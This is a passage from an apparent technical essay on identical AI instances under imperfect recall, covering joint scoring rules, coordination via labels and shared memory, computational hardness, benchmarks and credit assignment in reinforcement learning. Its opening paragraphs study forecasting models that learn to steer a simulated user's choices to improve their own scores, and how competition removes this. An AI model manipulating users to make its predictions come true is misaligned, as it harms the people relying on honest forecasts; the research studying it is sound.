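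In an earlier version of *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) also considers groups of forecasters who change their reports together. That analysis doesn't cover identical instances, because a member of such a group can still change its report alone. Identical instances can only change their reports together, and their joint penalties then always add up to 0. The later version allows an extra term that depends on the others' reports, which Hudson sets to zero for simplicity. For identical instances, this term would reward some reports over others regardless of the outcome, so it couldn't restore the incentive to report honestly.

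The incentive does survive in one kind of training. In a simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes, Hudson trained a model against a copy that made identical predictions, and treated the copy's predictions as fixed when computing each update. The joint score is then always 0, but its slope need not be, because a small change towards honesty still improves the model's own score. The benefit of steering is multiplied by the difference between the two scores, so it is 0. The simulated user chose partly at random, so every action had some chance of being taken and its forecast tested.

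Models without this competition became better at predicting the action the user took, because they influenced the choice, but their forecasts across all actions became worse and the user's results stopped improving early. With the competition, both the forecasts and the user's results kept improving. Hudson also tried to retrain models that had already learned to steer. Comparing two slightly different predictions, made by randomly switching off parts of the same network, removed the steering faster than using an exact copy, though the difference was not statistically significant.

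Treating the copy as fixed means training with CDT's assumption. This gives little evidence about how a deployed model will behave if it chooses its forecast by reasoning about its score and recognises that its competitor will reason the same way. For such a model, the hospital would need a competitor that can give a different answer, such as a separately developed system. That competitor would also have to be accurate, because a forecaster can gain by steering the hospital towards whichever option its competitor predicts badly.

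## What do labels, shared memory and random numbers change?

Identical forecasters can't correct each other because they can't give different reports. The same limit applies when instances need to divide work. Suppose two instances each pick task A or task B. Together they earn 1 if they pick different tasks and 0 if they pick the same one. Neither knows which instance it is, and they can't exchange messages.

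If the instances have no random numbers, both pick the same task and earn nothing. If each draws its own random number and picks A with probability p, their picks differ with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = 1/2, so the best policy earns 1/2 on average. But if the developer writes "instance 1" into one input and "instance 2" into the other, the policy can give A to the first and B to the second, which earns 1. The labels help, even though they contain no information about the tasks, because they split one information set into two, and a single policy can then assign a different action to each.

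With n instances and n tasks, an unlabelled instance that picks evenly misses any given task with probability 1 − 1/n. All n instances miss it with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, so the expected number of tasks they cover is

n(1 − (1 − 1/n)ⁿ).

When n unlabelled instances each pick one of n tasks uniformly at random, they cover an average of 1.5 tasks for n = 2 and about 6.5 for n = 10. As n grows, the share of tasks covered falls towards 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. No other policy shared by all the instances covers more tasks on average, because raising a task's probability adds less coverage the higher that probability already is. More instances can make up for missing labels, but covering nine of ten tasks on average takes 22 unlabelled instances, compared with nine labelled ones.

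The value of labels depends on the payment rule. If every completed task pays separately, ten unlabelled instances earn about 65% of what ten labelled ones would. If the project pays only when all ten tasks are done, the unlabelled instances succeed about once in 2,800 runs.

In other problems, acting alike still has some value. In the blog post *A puzzle for causal decision theory*, Schwarz describes two equally rational players who can't communicate. Each gets 2 if they choose differently, 1 if both choose the second option, and nothing if both choose the first. He suggests that there may be no determinate answer to what they should do, but there is one for two instances of the same policy. If each picks the second option with probability c, each expects 4c(1 − c) + c², just as the absent-minded driver does, so the best c is again 2/3, for a payoff of 4/3. Gilboa's two-agent version of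 the driver's problem has the same payoffs. Labels would let the instances choose differently and get 2 each, while without random numbers they would both choose the second option and get only 1.

### What each device adds

Private random numbers, which each instance draws for itself, let the instances act differently but do not let them coordinate. In the two-task example, if each instance picks A with probability p, both pick A with probability p² and both pick B with probability (1 − p)². No value of p makes both probabilities zero.

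A shared random number is one that every instance reads, such as one the developer copies into all their inputs. With only a shared number, unlabelled instances still have the same input, so they take the same action. The number can make both pick A in one run and both pick B in the next, but they never divide the tasks. If they also have private random numbers, the shared number can set p, the chance that each instance picks A, for the whole run. The chance that they pick differently is then the average of 2p(1 − p) over the possible values of p, which can't exceed 1/2.

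For the same reason, a shared random number never raises the best ex ante value when there is no opponent. It selects among policies, and the average value of several policies can't be higher than the value of the best one. It does help instances that have to agree with each other and remain unpredictable to an opponent. The penalty taker who forgets her first pick scores a quarter of the time if she picks evenly at random both times. If she could read the same random number each time, her picks would always agree, and she would score half the time.

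A shared memory can do more if the instances read and write it in turn. The first instance finds the memory empty, takes task A and records this. The second reads the record and takes B. The memory in effect labels the instances, because an instance that finds it empty can infer that it is first.

A memory can help even if its starting value is unknown. In a comment on a 2010 post about the driver on the blog The Big Questions, a reader suggested giving him a coin that he looks at and then turns over at each intersection. He continues if he finds heads and exits if he finds tails. If the coin starts on heads, he continues, turns it to tails and exits at the second intersection, which leads home. If it starts on tails, he exits too early. He therefore gets home half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if he tosses a fair coin at each intersection. With the payoffs used earlier, he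 averages 2, compared with 4/3 for the best policy without such a coin. A bit that each instance reads and then flips would help two instances with two tasks even more, because they earn 1 whichever value it starts with.

But shared memory doesn't help the instances coordinate if both read it before either has written to it, since both find it empty. If this happens with probability s, a policy that always takes A when the memory is empty earns 1 − s, while one that chooses between the actions with equal probability earns 1 − s/2. Private random numbers are therefore still useful as a backup.

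| What the instances have | Joint actions they can produce | Best payoff with two tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Both A or both B | 0 |
| A shared random number | Any random mix of both A and both B | 0 |
| Private random numbers | Independent picks with the same p | 1/2 |
| Shared and private random numbers | Any random mix of such policies | 1/2 |
| Labels, or a memory used in order | Any assignment of tasks | 1 |

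A fair score compares a policy only with the joint actions the instances could have produced. An evaluator who expects unlabelled instances to earn 1 would blame their policy for a loss that no policy could avoid. If the developer later adds labels, the policy of picking evenly still earns 1/2, but the instances could now do better.

### Randomising once or at every step

A pure strategy fixes one action for each information set. Game theorists distinguish two ways of randomising. A player with a mixed strategy draws a pure strategy at random before the game starts and follows it throughout. A player with a behavioural strategy draws an action independently at each decision point. The policies in earlier sections are behavioural strategies.

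By Kuhn's theorem, if a player has perfect recall, any mixed strategy has a behavioural strategy that reaches every outcome with the same probability, and vice versa. Suppose a player picks left or right twice, and her mixed strategy is to pick left both times or right both times with equal probability. If she remembers her first pick, she can get the same result by picking left or right with equal probability the first time and repeating that pick the second time. In general, a player who remembers what she has done so far can work out which pure strategies she could still be following and randomise accordingly. The penalty taker can't do this because she has forgotten her first pick.

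Forgetting of this kind makes mixed strategies more powerful than behavioural ones, but with absentmindedness each can produce results that the other can't. Neither of the driver's pure strategies takes him home, so no mixed strategy does either, whereas a behavioural strategy sometimes does. A mixed strategy can send him to the first exit half the time and to the motel the other half, but no behavioural strategy can do this without sometimes taking him home. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* excludes absentmindedness partly because, with it, mixtures of pure strategies no longer include all the best strategies.

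In *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*, Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) represent this difference with graphs that show which decision rule controls each decision. A forgetful agent has a separate rule for each decision, while an absent-minded agent has one rule with arrows to several decisions. Each of those arrows stands for an independent draw. The absent-minded agent's graph also describes unlabelled instances with private random numbers.

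Fox and colleagues use an example to show that a game may have no equilibrium in behavioural strategies. Bob plays matching pennies against Alice. His coin starts heads up, and he decides whether to turn it over. When he sees heads, he can't remember whether he has already decided, so he decides again. If he keeps heads the first time and turns the coin the second, he loses 2. Suppose he turns it with probability t each time he decides, and Alice plays heads or tails with equal probability. Either final face is then worth 0 to him on average, so his expected payoff is −2t(1 − t), and he does best not to randomise. But then Alice can predict his coin and beat him every time.

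If Bob can instead use one fair toss at the outset to decide whether always to turn or always to keep, he avoids the penalty and stays unpredictable. Fox and colleagues point out that this changes the game, because both of his decisions now depend on that toss. An agent that forgets everything can't carry out a mixed strategy unless someone gives it the result again whenever it acts. Fox and colleagues also describe behavioural mixtures, in which an agent randomises at the outset and again at each decision, which corresponds to having both shared and private random numbers.

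### Can a coin help someone who forgets how it fell?

Choosing by coin toss is hard to justify in standard decision theory, since the value of the toss is only an average of the values of the options it selects from. Zollman (2019) examines several defences of the practice in *On the normative status of mixed strategies* and concludes that it is hard to make sense of without accepting some difficult consequences. A forgetful agent seems to have even less use for a coin, because by its next decision it has forgotten how the coin landed.

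This forgetting does not harm the driver. He gets home only if he continues at one intersection and exits at the other, so he needs a fresh toss at each.

However, the coin looks useless to the driver once he is at an intersection. Aumann and colleagues' calculation showed that under the best plan, continuing, exiting and tossing are all worth the same to him there. The coin's benefit appears only in a comparison of whole policies. In *Lost memories and useless coins*, Schwarz points out that the driver needn't even have decided to use a coin. His state of mind is also stable if he is undecided, as long as the probability he expects to use is 2/3 on average.

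The driver's beliefs about the coin can also be odd. Suppose he knows that it lands on "continue" with probability 2/3. A thirder assigns probability 2/3 to the toss he is about to make landing on "continue". A halfer who divides each run's probability equally between its intersections assigns 5/9, which is 1/3 for being at the first and continuing plus 2/9 for being at the second and continuing. The halfer's answer seems to conflict with David Lewis's principle linking beliefs to known chances. Schwarz replies that Lewis stated the principle only for initial beliefs, and that although the first and second tosses have objective chances, it is debatable whether "this toss" does.

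*Absentmindedness and persistent instability*, an entry on Schwarz's blog, describes an interpretation of the driver's problem in which even randomising doesn't let him settle on a choice. A problem is unstable if deciding on one option always makes another look better. In the classic example, Death has predicted where you will be tomorrow and is waiting there. Deciding to stay in Damascus gives you reason to flee to Aleppo, and deciding to flee gives you reason to stay. An instance that has to reach its choice by deliberating could keep switching in this way, but a designer who computes the best policy in advance won't.

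### A team as one player

Teammates who share a goal but can't talk freely face similar limits. *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation* models such a team as a single player, the coordinator, who acts for every member but, on each member's turn, knows only what that member knows. When the turn passes from one member to another, the coordinator forgets whatever only the first member knew. The coordinator therefore has imperfect recall even if each member has a perfect memory. If members can send limited messages, each message appears in the game tree as an action that others can observe.

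The coordinator is useful because it can change several members' actions at once, so it doesn't get stuck in an arrangement that no member can improve alone.

The 2026 paper on team games gives an example of when a shared random number is useful. The first member alone sees a randomly chosen 0 or 1, then publicly announces a 0 or a 1. The second member and an opponent each guess the original number. The team wins if its own guess is right and the opponent's is wrong. If a win counts as 1 and every other result as −1, a team whose members can only randomise separately can guarantee itself at most −1/2, because any announcement that helps the second member also helps the opponent. The team gets −1/2 if both guessers guess at random, since it then wins a quarter of the time.

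Now suppose the members toss a coin together before the game and keep the result secret. The first member announces the true number on heads and the opposite on tails. The second member knows how the coin fell, so he always guesses correctly. The opponent learns nothing and is wrong half the time, so the team's value rises to 0. In the terms used above, the coordinator has switched from a behavioural strategy to a mixed one.

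Conversely, the paper shows that any game of the type it covers can be turned into a team game by giving each information set to a different member. But applying this model directly to unlabelled instances would be a mistake. Team members have their own information sets, so a plan can assign them different actions, and in that sense they already have labels. Two unlabelled instances choosing between tasks A and B share one information set. An analyst who modelled them as two team members would expect them to earn 1, when they can earn at most 1/2.

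### What is memory worth?

Berker and colleagues define the value of recall as a player's payoff with perfect recall divided by her payoff without it. With perfect recall, the player remembers everything she once knew but is told nothing else. In one of their examples, a player gets at most 2/3 without recall and 3/2 with it, so the value of recall is 9/4. She would get 2 if she could also see a chance event that she had never observed, but the value of recall excludes that extra gain because it comes from new information.

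A single player who chooses the best policy can gain from recall only if the game involves absentmindedness or chance. Without either, the value of recall is 1. She never passes through the same information set twice, so she can pick the best outcome in advance and fix the action she needs at each information set on the way.

How much a player loses by being absent-minded depends on the path she wants to take. If only one information set repeats on that path, she is most likely to complete it by playing each action there in proportion to how often the path requires it. In the earlier example, where a player earns 6 for continuing twice and then exiting, she should continue with probability 2/3, which succeeds with probability 4/27. She would then get 8/9 on average, compared with 6 under perfect recall, so the value of recall, which is the ratio of the two, is 27/4. Berker and colleagues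 prove that in games without chance, the value of recall is at most 1 divided by the highest probability with which an absent-minded player can complete the path to the best outcome. For the absent-minded driver, that limit is 4, and the actual value of recall is 3.

Their worst case is a player called Lenny, who has to choose left in the first half of n rounds and right in the second half. He earns 1 if every choice is correct and nothing otherwise, and he loses his memory after each round. His best strategy is to choose evenly at random, which succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ. For ten rounds, this is less than one in a thousand. If he could count the rounds, he would always succeed.

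Chance causes a different kind of loss. Dory sees which of n options is picked at random and has to name it twice. She names it correctly the first time but then forgets it, so she succeeds with probability 1/n. Private random numbers can't help her, since they don't tell her which option was picked. When a game involves both chance and absentmindedness, the two limits on the value of recall multiply.

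More recall can also hurt. The investment bot, for example, loses its customer's trust if it has a good memory. Berker and colleagues show that for any fraction, however small, there is a two-player game in which giving one player perfect recall cuts both players' payoffs to at most that fraction of what they were.

Even a player with no opponent can end up at a worse equilibrium if she remembers her earlier move. In another of their examples, she moves twice. Going left both times earns 1, and going right and then left earns a tiny amount. If she can't remember her first move, the only equilibrium is to go left both times. If she can, she may plan to go right and then left, but to go right second if she went left first. With this plan, she gains nothing by starting with left, and because she never starts with left, she never has a reason to correct what she planned to do after it.

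This problem comes from the equilibrium concept, because the player could always ignore what she remembers and still earn 1. Berker and colleagues remove it by requiring a plan to make sense even at points that the player would reach only by a small mistake. With this requirement, perfect recall never harms a single player, but regaining only some of her memories still can. Choosing which memories to restore, when there is room for only a few, is also computationally hard.

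### Choosing to forget

If memory can do harm, an agent may want to give some of it up. *Conditional Recall* models this with a hypothetical pill called X, which a player can take once during a game. The pill has no effect on payoffs. Afterwards, the player remembers taking it but can no longer distinguish certain histories, and the other players see that she took it. She can use it to erase something she has learned or to commit to forgetting something she has yet to learn.

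Forgetting can help someone sell information. The paper imagines an American agent in the Soviet Union who wants to sell a list of names to the KGB. The KGB won't pay for a list it hasn't checked, but once it has read the names, it has no reason to pay. If the KGB can commit to forgetting the list unless it pays, the agent can safely show it first. Forgetting can also speed up bargaining. Someone who forgets earlier offers can't build a reputation for holding out, which might otherwise delay an agreement.

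These benefits depend on the other side believing the forgetting is real. Humans can't prove they have forgotten something, and a computer program may have a hidden copy. The paper therefore relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that keep data from the rest of the machine and let outsiders verify which program is running. It suggests that separate instances of a language model could hold private information there, check each other's reasoning for leaks and then delete what they learned. The protection isn't complete. Researchers have extracted information from such hardware by observing its timing and memory access patterns.

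With several instances, deletion also has to cover everything they share. If one instance forgets an offer but another can still read it in their shared notes, the other side has no reason to trust the promise to delete it.

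## Can the best common policy be computed?

A designer who knows what the instances can see, remember and share still has to work out which policy is best. The coin case takes a few lines of algebra. For larger problems, no known method is guaranteed to find the best policy in a reasonable time.

### Ex ante value as a polynomial

Ex ante value is the sum of the payoffs, each multiplied by the probabilities along its path. The policy sets some of these probabilities and chance sets the rest, so the value is a polynomial in the policy's probabilities. Its degree is at most the largest number of choices on any one path. The absent-minded driver makes at most two choices, and his value, 4p − 3p², has degree 2. With ten instances in one run, the degree can reach ten.

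Conversely, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2020) showed in *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* how to build a one-player game for any polynomial. For example, in the game for 2x²y − 3xyz, x, y and z are the probabilities of going left at three information sets, and chance picks one of the two terms with equal probability. For 2x²y, the player passes through the x set twice and the y set once, and gets 4 if she goes left every time. For −3xyz, she passes through each set once, and gets −6 if she goes left every time. All other paths give 0. The payoffs are twice the coefficients because chance picks each term only half the time.

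A fast general method for finding the best policy would therefore also maximise any polynomial over probabilities, and nobody has such a method.

### Why the maximum is hard to find

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems, such as whether a school can schedule its exams without clashes, for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is NP-hard if a quick method for solving it would give quick methods for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists think it is impossible to solve every problem in NP quickly.

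In 2023, Tewolde and colleagues proved that deciding whether any policy reaches a given ex ante value is NP-hard, even with a single information set and at most three moves on each path. With perfect recall, known methods find the best policy quickly.

Computing the best common policy can be hard even when only two instances each make one choice. Suppose two unlabelled instances each pick one person from a social network, and they earn 1 if they pick two different people who know each other. A theorem that Motzkin and Straus proved in 1965 implies that one best policy is to pick uniformly at random from the largest group whose members all know one another. If that group has k members, the instances earn 1 with probability 1 − 1/k. But finding the largest such group is NP-hard. Labels would make the task trivial, because the policy could assign each instance a different person from any pair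 of acquaintances and always earn 1.

Finding a policy that is close to the best is also hard in general. According to Tewolde and colleagues, it is NP-hard to tell whether some policy reaches a target payoff or all policies fall short of it by at least a fixed margin, for any margin below an eighth of the payoff range.

Absentmindedness makes the exact question even harder. Without it, some policy that never randomises is always among the best, so a computer can write that policy down and check it. But when instances are absentminded, the best policy may require probabilities that are irrational numbers. Gimbert and colleagues proved that the exact question is in that case as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has any solution in real numbers.

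The difficulty depends more on the number of available actions than on the number of instances. Tewolde and colleagues describe a method that runs quickly as long as the total number of actions across all information sets is fixed. If a thousand instances share one information set and can only accept or decline, ex ante value is a polynomial in a single probability, and its maximum is easy to find. The network problem is hard with just two instances because each instance chooses among many people.

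### Settling for a stable policy

A designer who can't find the best policy can look for an equilibrium under CDT with thirding. Tewolde and colleagues proved that these equilibria are exactly the first-order optima (Karush-Kuhn-Tucker points) of ex ante value. At such a point, no shift of probability between actions at one information set has a positive first-order effect on that value. Gradient methods, which repeatedly move a policy in the direction that raises its value fastest, can therefore find these equilibria.

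Small changes can increase the player's earnings even when the slope is zero. In the earlier tree where the player earns 5 for going left, then right, then choosing X, always choosing centre is an equilibrium that earns 0. If she moves a probability of 0.05 to left and another 0.05 to right, and then chooses X, she earns 5 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0125. The slope is zero because this gain grows with the square of the change.

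Finding such an equilibrium to very high precision is still hard, but probably less hard than an NP-hard problem. The relevant complexity class is CLS (continuous local search). It contains search problems that always have a solution because small improvements to some smooth quantity must eventually end, though perhaps only after an enormous number of steps. A CLS-complete problem is in this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it.

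Tewolde and colleagues proved that the equilibrium problem is CLS-complete if one can easily compute a positive lower limit on expected visits to an information set. The limit must hold under every policy that ever reaches the set. The proof needs this condition because an instance's own valuation of an action is the slope of ex ante value divided by the expected number of visits. If an information set is visited once in a billion runs, a tiny error in the slope becomes a huge error in the valuation. The driver's problem meets the condition because he reaches at least one intersection on every trip. In their 2024 paper, Tewolde and colleagues avoid the condition by measuring gains ex ante, without the division. They also point out that gradient methods are fast when moderate precision is enough.

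The drawback is that the equilibrium may be a poor policy. In the network problem, suppose three people know one another and no outsider knows all three. Picking evenly among them is an equilibrium under CDT with thirding and earns 2/3. This holds even if the network also contains fifty people who all know one another, though picking evenly among those fifty would earn 0.98. Always picking someone whom nobody knows is also an equilibrium, and it earns 0.

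Neither of these policies is an equilibrium under EDT with double halving, because with one information set its equilibria are the best policies. Finding one therefore means solving the NP-hard problem. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether CDT is more suitable for agents with limited computing power because it requires less computation. The network problem is a reason for caution, since CDT requires less computation there partly because its equilibria include worse policies.

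### How regret matching works

The standard gradient method, projected gradient descent, takes a step along the slope. If the result isn't a valid set of probabilities, it moves to the nearest one that is. Someone has to choose the step size.

Regret matching, a method known from poker programs, needs no step size. At each information set, it computes each action's value with the rest of the policy held fixed and subtracts the average value under the current probabilities. It adds this difference, called the action's regret, to a running total for the action, then sets the new probabilities in proportion to the positive totals. If no total is positive, the probabilities stay as they are. A variant called regret matching plus resets negative totals to zero in every round.

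For example, if the driver continues with probability q, the weighted totals from Aumann and colleagues' calculation are 4 − 2q for continuing and 4q for exiting. At q = 1/2, these totals are 3 and 2, with an average of 2.5. Continuing therefore has a regret of 0.5, and exiting has a regret of −0.5, which the variant resets to zero. All the weight is now on continuing, so q jumps to 1.

There, continuing is worth 2, exiting is worth 4, and the average is 2. The running totals become 0.5 and 2, so q drops to 0.5/2.5 = 0.2. The next two values of q are about 0.656 and 0.664, already close to the best plan, q = 2/3.

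Such large jumps can also make a policy worse. Suppose Lenny, who forgets everything after each round, wins 16 for choosing left twice and then right twice. If he chooses left with probability x, his ex ante value is 16x²(1 − x)², which peaks at 1 when x = 1/2. From any other starting point strictly between 0 and 1, regret matching jumps to always left or always right. Both win nothing, and he stays there because changing a single choice still wins nothing. Gradient descent would reach the peak if it started close enough to 1/2, so Tewolde and colleagues use this polynomial as a warning. They also give a polynomial on which regret matching finds the peak and gradient descent can get stuck.

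*Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (Anagnostides, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) proves that regret matching plus always reaches a first-order optimum, up to an error of ε, in a number of rounds that grows at most like 1/ε⁴. With several information sets, this bound requires suitable starting totals, and the paper proves only a 1/ε⁸ bound for the usual start at zero. Plain regret matching can take exponentially many rounds, even when two players have the same payoffs, because a player won't use a good action again until its large negative total has risen above zero.

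### A test on 61 problems

In 2026, Tewolde and colleagues published the first benchmark for decisions under imperfect recall, with 61 problems of three kinds. In some, testers may simulate the agent before release. In others, the agent must find suitable candidates, such as blood donors, in a network, but it forgets every unsuitable person it has picked. The rest are randomly generated trees.

The paper compares Gurobi, a commercial solver that searches for a provably best policy, with seven first-order methods. AMSGrad is a gradient method that adapts its steps to past slopes. The "optimistic" and "predictive" variants use the last slope as a guess for the next one.

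Each run had a limit of four hours, or twelve for three of the largest network problems. The first-order methods also stopped after 6,000 rounds or once they were within a millionth of a first-order optimum. They started from 12 random policies, and the paper reports the median. The authors tuned the gradient methods on each problem, keeping the best of four step sizes for projected gradient descent and the best of 27 settings for AMSGrad.

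| Method | Converged | Reached the best value found |
|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 27.9% | 36.1% |
| Projected gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| Optimistic gradient descent | 72.1% | 44.3% |
| AMSGrad | 98.4% | 60.7% |
| Regret matching | 83.6% | 70.5% |
| Regret matching plus | 90.2% | 70.5% |
| Predictive regret matching | 78.7% | 73.8% |
| Predictive regret matching plus | 80.3% | 70.5% |

When Gurobi converges, it has proved that no policy does better, but when the other methods converge, they have only found a stable policy. For example, on a network problem with 2.2 million nodes, AMSGrad converged in 23 minutes at a value of 15.87. Regret matching plus took more than three hours but reached 16.36. Projected gradient descent had not converged after four hours and had reached 16.20.

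Gurobi rarely finished on trees with more than about 20,000 nodes, or 100,000 for the simulation problems. Where it did finish, the first-order methods usually matched its value. On a random tree with 7,000 nodes, however, they stopped within seconds at 0.49 or 0.50, while Gurobi took 25 minutes to prove that the best possible value was 0.53. Nobody knows the best value for the largest trees, so the 70.5% figure means only that no competitor did better.

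All the problems are tabular, which means the computer stores the whole tree and a separate probability for every action at every information set. The largest tree has about 23 million nodes. None of the tests involved a language model, which can receive too many different texts to list in a table. The paper suggests reinforcement learning for problems that don't fit in a table.

### When the instances face an opponent

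A single decision maker always has a best policy, even if it is hard to find. When there is an opponent, a Nash equilibrium may not exist. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each player, such that no player can gain by switching to another policy while the others keep theirs. Every finite game with perfect recall has one, but a game with imperfect recall may not.

If the penalty taker forgets her first pick and must randomise separately at each pick, the game has no equilibrium. If the goalkeeper favours one side, she does best always to shoot at the other, and he will then switch to that side. If he jumps to each side equally often, she does best to pick one side both times so that her picks agree, but then he does better to jump to that side.

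If the kicker must reveal her policy first, she can guarantee a goal only a quarter of the time, by picking each option with equal probability. If the goalkeeper must reveal his first, he can keep her from scoring more than half the time. Tewolde and colleagues show that when one player's gain is the other's loss, a Nash equilibrium exists if and only if these two values are equal. Deciding whether a game has one is probably harder than any problem in NP, because it requires determining whether there is a set of policies from which no player can gain by deviating.

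Lambert and colleagues proved that an equilibrium under CDT with thirding always exists. In the penalty game, one such equilibrium is for both players to choose between their options with equal probability every time. If the penalty taker changes only one pick, her two picks still agree half the time, so she gains nothing. Since she is never absent-minded, this is also an equilibrium under EDT. But EDT may have no equilibrium when a game has both absentmindedness and opponents. In the game between the absent-minded driver and the policeman, each player has one information set, so an EDT equilibrium would have to be a Nash equilibrium, and the game has none. A Nash equilibrium would always exist if players could use mixed strategies, as Lambert and colleagues point out.

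With several players, finding an equilibrium under CDT with thirding is PPAD-complete. The class PPAD also includes finding a Nash equilibrium in ordinary games, so by this measure forgetting adds no difficulty.

*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) looks for concave games, which always have a Nash equilibrium. In a concave game, the average of two of a player's policies earns her at least the average of their payoffs. The game of the driver who flees the policeman is not concave, because averaging two of her policies can earn her less than that. However, checking whether a game with imperfect recall is concave is itself computationally hard.

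## How should training credit each instance for a joint result?

Tabular methods such as regret matching don't suit language models, so developers train them by reinforcement learning. They let a model act, score the result, and adjust its weights so that well-scored actions become more likely. When several instances act in one run, the developer also needs a credit rule to determine which reward reinforces which instance's action. The wrong credit rule can move a model away from the best common policy, even if every reward is correct.

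### How a policy gradient works

Suppose a single instance accepts a bet with probability p. Accepting earns A on average and declining earns D, so the expected reward is pA + (1 − p)D, and its slope in p is A − D. The trainer doesn't know A or D. After each run, she sees only the reward for the action the instance took.

A policy-gradient method still follows the slope on average. It multiplies the observed reward by the slope of the logarithm of the action's probability, then changes p by a small fraction of the result. The slope of ln p is 1/p, so a rewarded acceptance raises p. The slope of ln(1 − p) is −1/(1 − p), so a rewarded refusal lowers it. Since acceptances occur with probability p and refusals with probability 1 − p, the average update is

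p × A/p − (1 − p) × D/(1 − p) = A − D.

Dividing by an action's probability corrects for common actions coming up more often. If p, the probability of accepting, is 0.9, the instance refuses about once in ten runs, but each refusal has nine times the weight of an acceptance.

Trainers usually subtract a baseline, such as the average reward, before they multiply. This lowers A and D by the same amount, so the average update stays the same, but individual updates are less noisy. In a language model, the probabilities depend on billions of weights, and the method adjusts each weight by the slope of the log probability with respect to that weight.

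### Several instances with the same weights

If several instances act in one run, the probability of the run is the product of the probabilities of their actions and of any chance events. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. Chance events drop out, because their probabilities don't depend on the weights. The slope of ex ante value V is therefore

slope of V = average over runs of [R(run) × Σ slope of ln P(action of instance i)].

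If a trainer credits each instance's action with the whole run's reward and adds up the updates, training follows the slope of ex ante value. This is the sampled version of the slope identity behind CDT with thirding. The trainer doesn't need to assign probabilities to heads and tails, because a run with two instances contributes two terms to the sum.

In the coin case, suppose the organiser pays for every acceptance and p is 1/2. An acceptance then has a weight of 2 and a refusal a weight of −2. On heads, the instance accepts half the time, which gives an update of −10 × 2 = −20. Otherwise the reward is 0, so the average update is −10. On tails, both instances accept a quarter of the time, which gives an update of 12 × (2 + 2) = 48. The update is 0 if only one accepts, because the weights cancel, and also if neither does, because the reward is 0. The average update on tails is therefore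 12. Since the coin is fair, the overall average is +1, which is the slope of the ex ante value, which is p. The averages of −10 and 12 are the same for every p between 0 and 1.

When both instances accept on tails, each gets credit for the full 12, so the credit adds up to twice what the purse received. The credits don't have to add up to the proceeds, because training depends only on the difference between the credit for accepting and the credit for declining. With the other instance's action held fixed, that difference is 6, which is what one acceptance adds.

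Because these payoffs add up, the trainer could also credit each instance with only its own 6. This would reduce the noise without changing the average update. At p = 1/2, the variance of the update on tails would fall from 432 to 72.

### Dividing by the number of instances

Dividing each run's update by its number of instances teaches the policy to decline a bet that gains 1 on average when the instances always accept. A trainer might do this so that a run with two instances doesn't count for more than a run with one. The division leaves the average on heads at −10 but lowers the average on tails from 12 to 6, so the overall average becomes −2.

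| Payment rule | Slope with full credit | Training ends at p = | Slope after dividing | Training ends at p = |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every acceptance | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| One instance drawn at random | −2 | 0 | −3.5 | 0 |
| Only if all accept | 6p − 5 | 0, or 1 from a start above 5/6 | 3p − 5 | 0 |
| Once if any accepts | 1 − 6p | 1/6 | −2 − 3p | 0 |

The slope of −2 is correct for a different payment rule, in which the organiser settles the bet of one randomly chosen instance. By dividing, the trainer has switched to that rule.

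Splitting the reward equally among the instances has the same effect. Under the any-accept rule, training still ends at p = 0 and misses the 1/12 that the best policy earns, even though splitting is most tempting there because the purse receives 6 only once. Under the all-accept rule, splitting happens to help because it removes the bad stopping point at p = 1.

A less obvious version of the mistake is to add up the updates from a batch of runs and divide by the total number of actions in the batch. The average update is then −0.67 for two runs and −0.2 for three, and it is positive only for four or more. In a large batch the division is harmless because it only rescales the update, to about +0.67. The result depends on the size of the batch, much as the best pooled forecast depends on the size of the pool.

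### Where training with a shared reward stops

Full credit moves the shared policy toward higher ex ante value, but training can stop at a local optimum, where no small change to that policy raises the value further. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) shows that at such a point, no single player can gain by changing its own policy alone, even by a large amount. The result applies when all players receive the same payoff and their roles are interchangeable.

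The proof works because the effects of small changes nearly add up. If one player could gain by switching to some action, all players could gain by each shifting a little probability to it, so the shared policy would not be a local optimum.

Suppose a developer has trained one set of weights, shared by all instances, to a local optimum. By the theorem, she can't raise the common payoff by training a single copy further while the others stay fixed. To raise it, she has to change at least two copies.

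The local optimum can still be bad. In the coin case, always accepting is a local optimum under the all-accept rule even though it loses 2 on average, because the guarantee rules out only improvements that one instance could make alone.

Emmons and colleagues also give a version of the two-task problem with two self-driving taxis and two groups of passengers, one going home and one going to work. The taxis earn 2 if they serve different groups and 1 if they serve the same one. The best common policy is again to toss a coin, which earns 1.5 on average. But if one taxi begins to favour home even slightly, the other does best by always going to work, and their average earnings can then rise towards 2. For games where randomising matters, they prove that a local optimum of the shared policy is stable under small separate changes by several players only if it doesn't randomise.

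In test games from a standard generator, with two to five players and two to five actions, the best common policy found was unstable in 36% to 60% of cases when payoffs were random. It was always stable in games that reward everyone for choosing the same action. Since all the taxis run on the same weights, their policies can't diverge during joint training. The instability matters once developers or users adjust copies separately.

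Sometimes the simple common policy is best anyway. Ten robots get a reward of 1 if all of them choose action a, and slightly more if exactly one chooses b and the other nine choose c. Without labels, their best attempt at the second plan is for each to choose b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, which succeeds only 39% of the time. Choosing a is better unless the second plan's reward is more than about 2.6.

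The theorem has limits when applied to language models. It assumes that training can move a little probability to any single action while keeping the probabilities of the other actions in proportion, and Emmons and colleagues note that this isn't possible for every kind of learned policy. It also assumes a common or nearly common payoff.

### Crediting each copy with its own payoff

Two copies of a model play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, it gets −1 and its twin gets 2. Cooperating therefore lowers a copy's own payoff by 1 and raises its twin's by 2. If one copy cooperates with probability a and its twin with probability b, the first copy's expected payoff is 2b − a.

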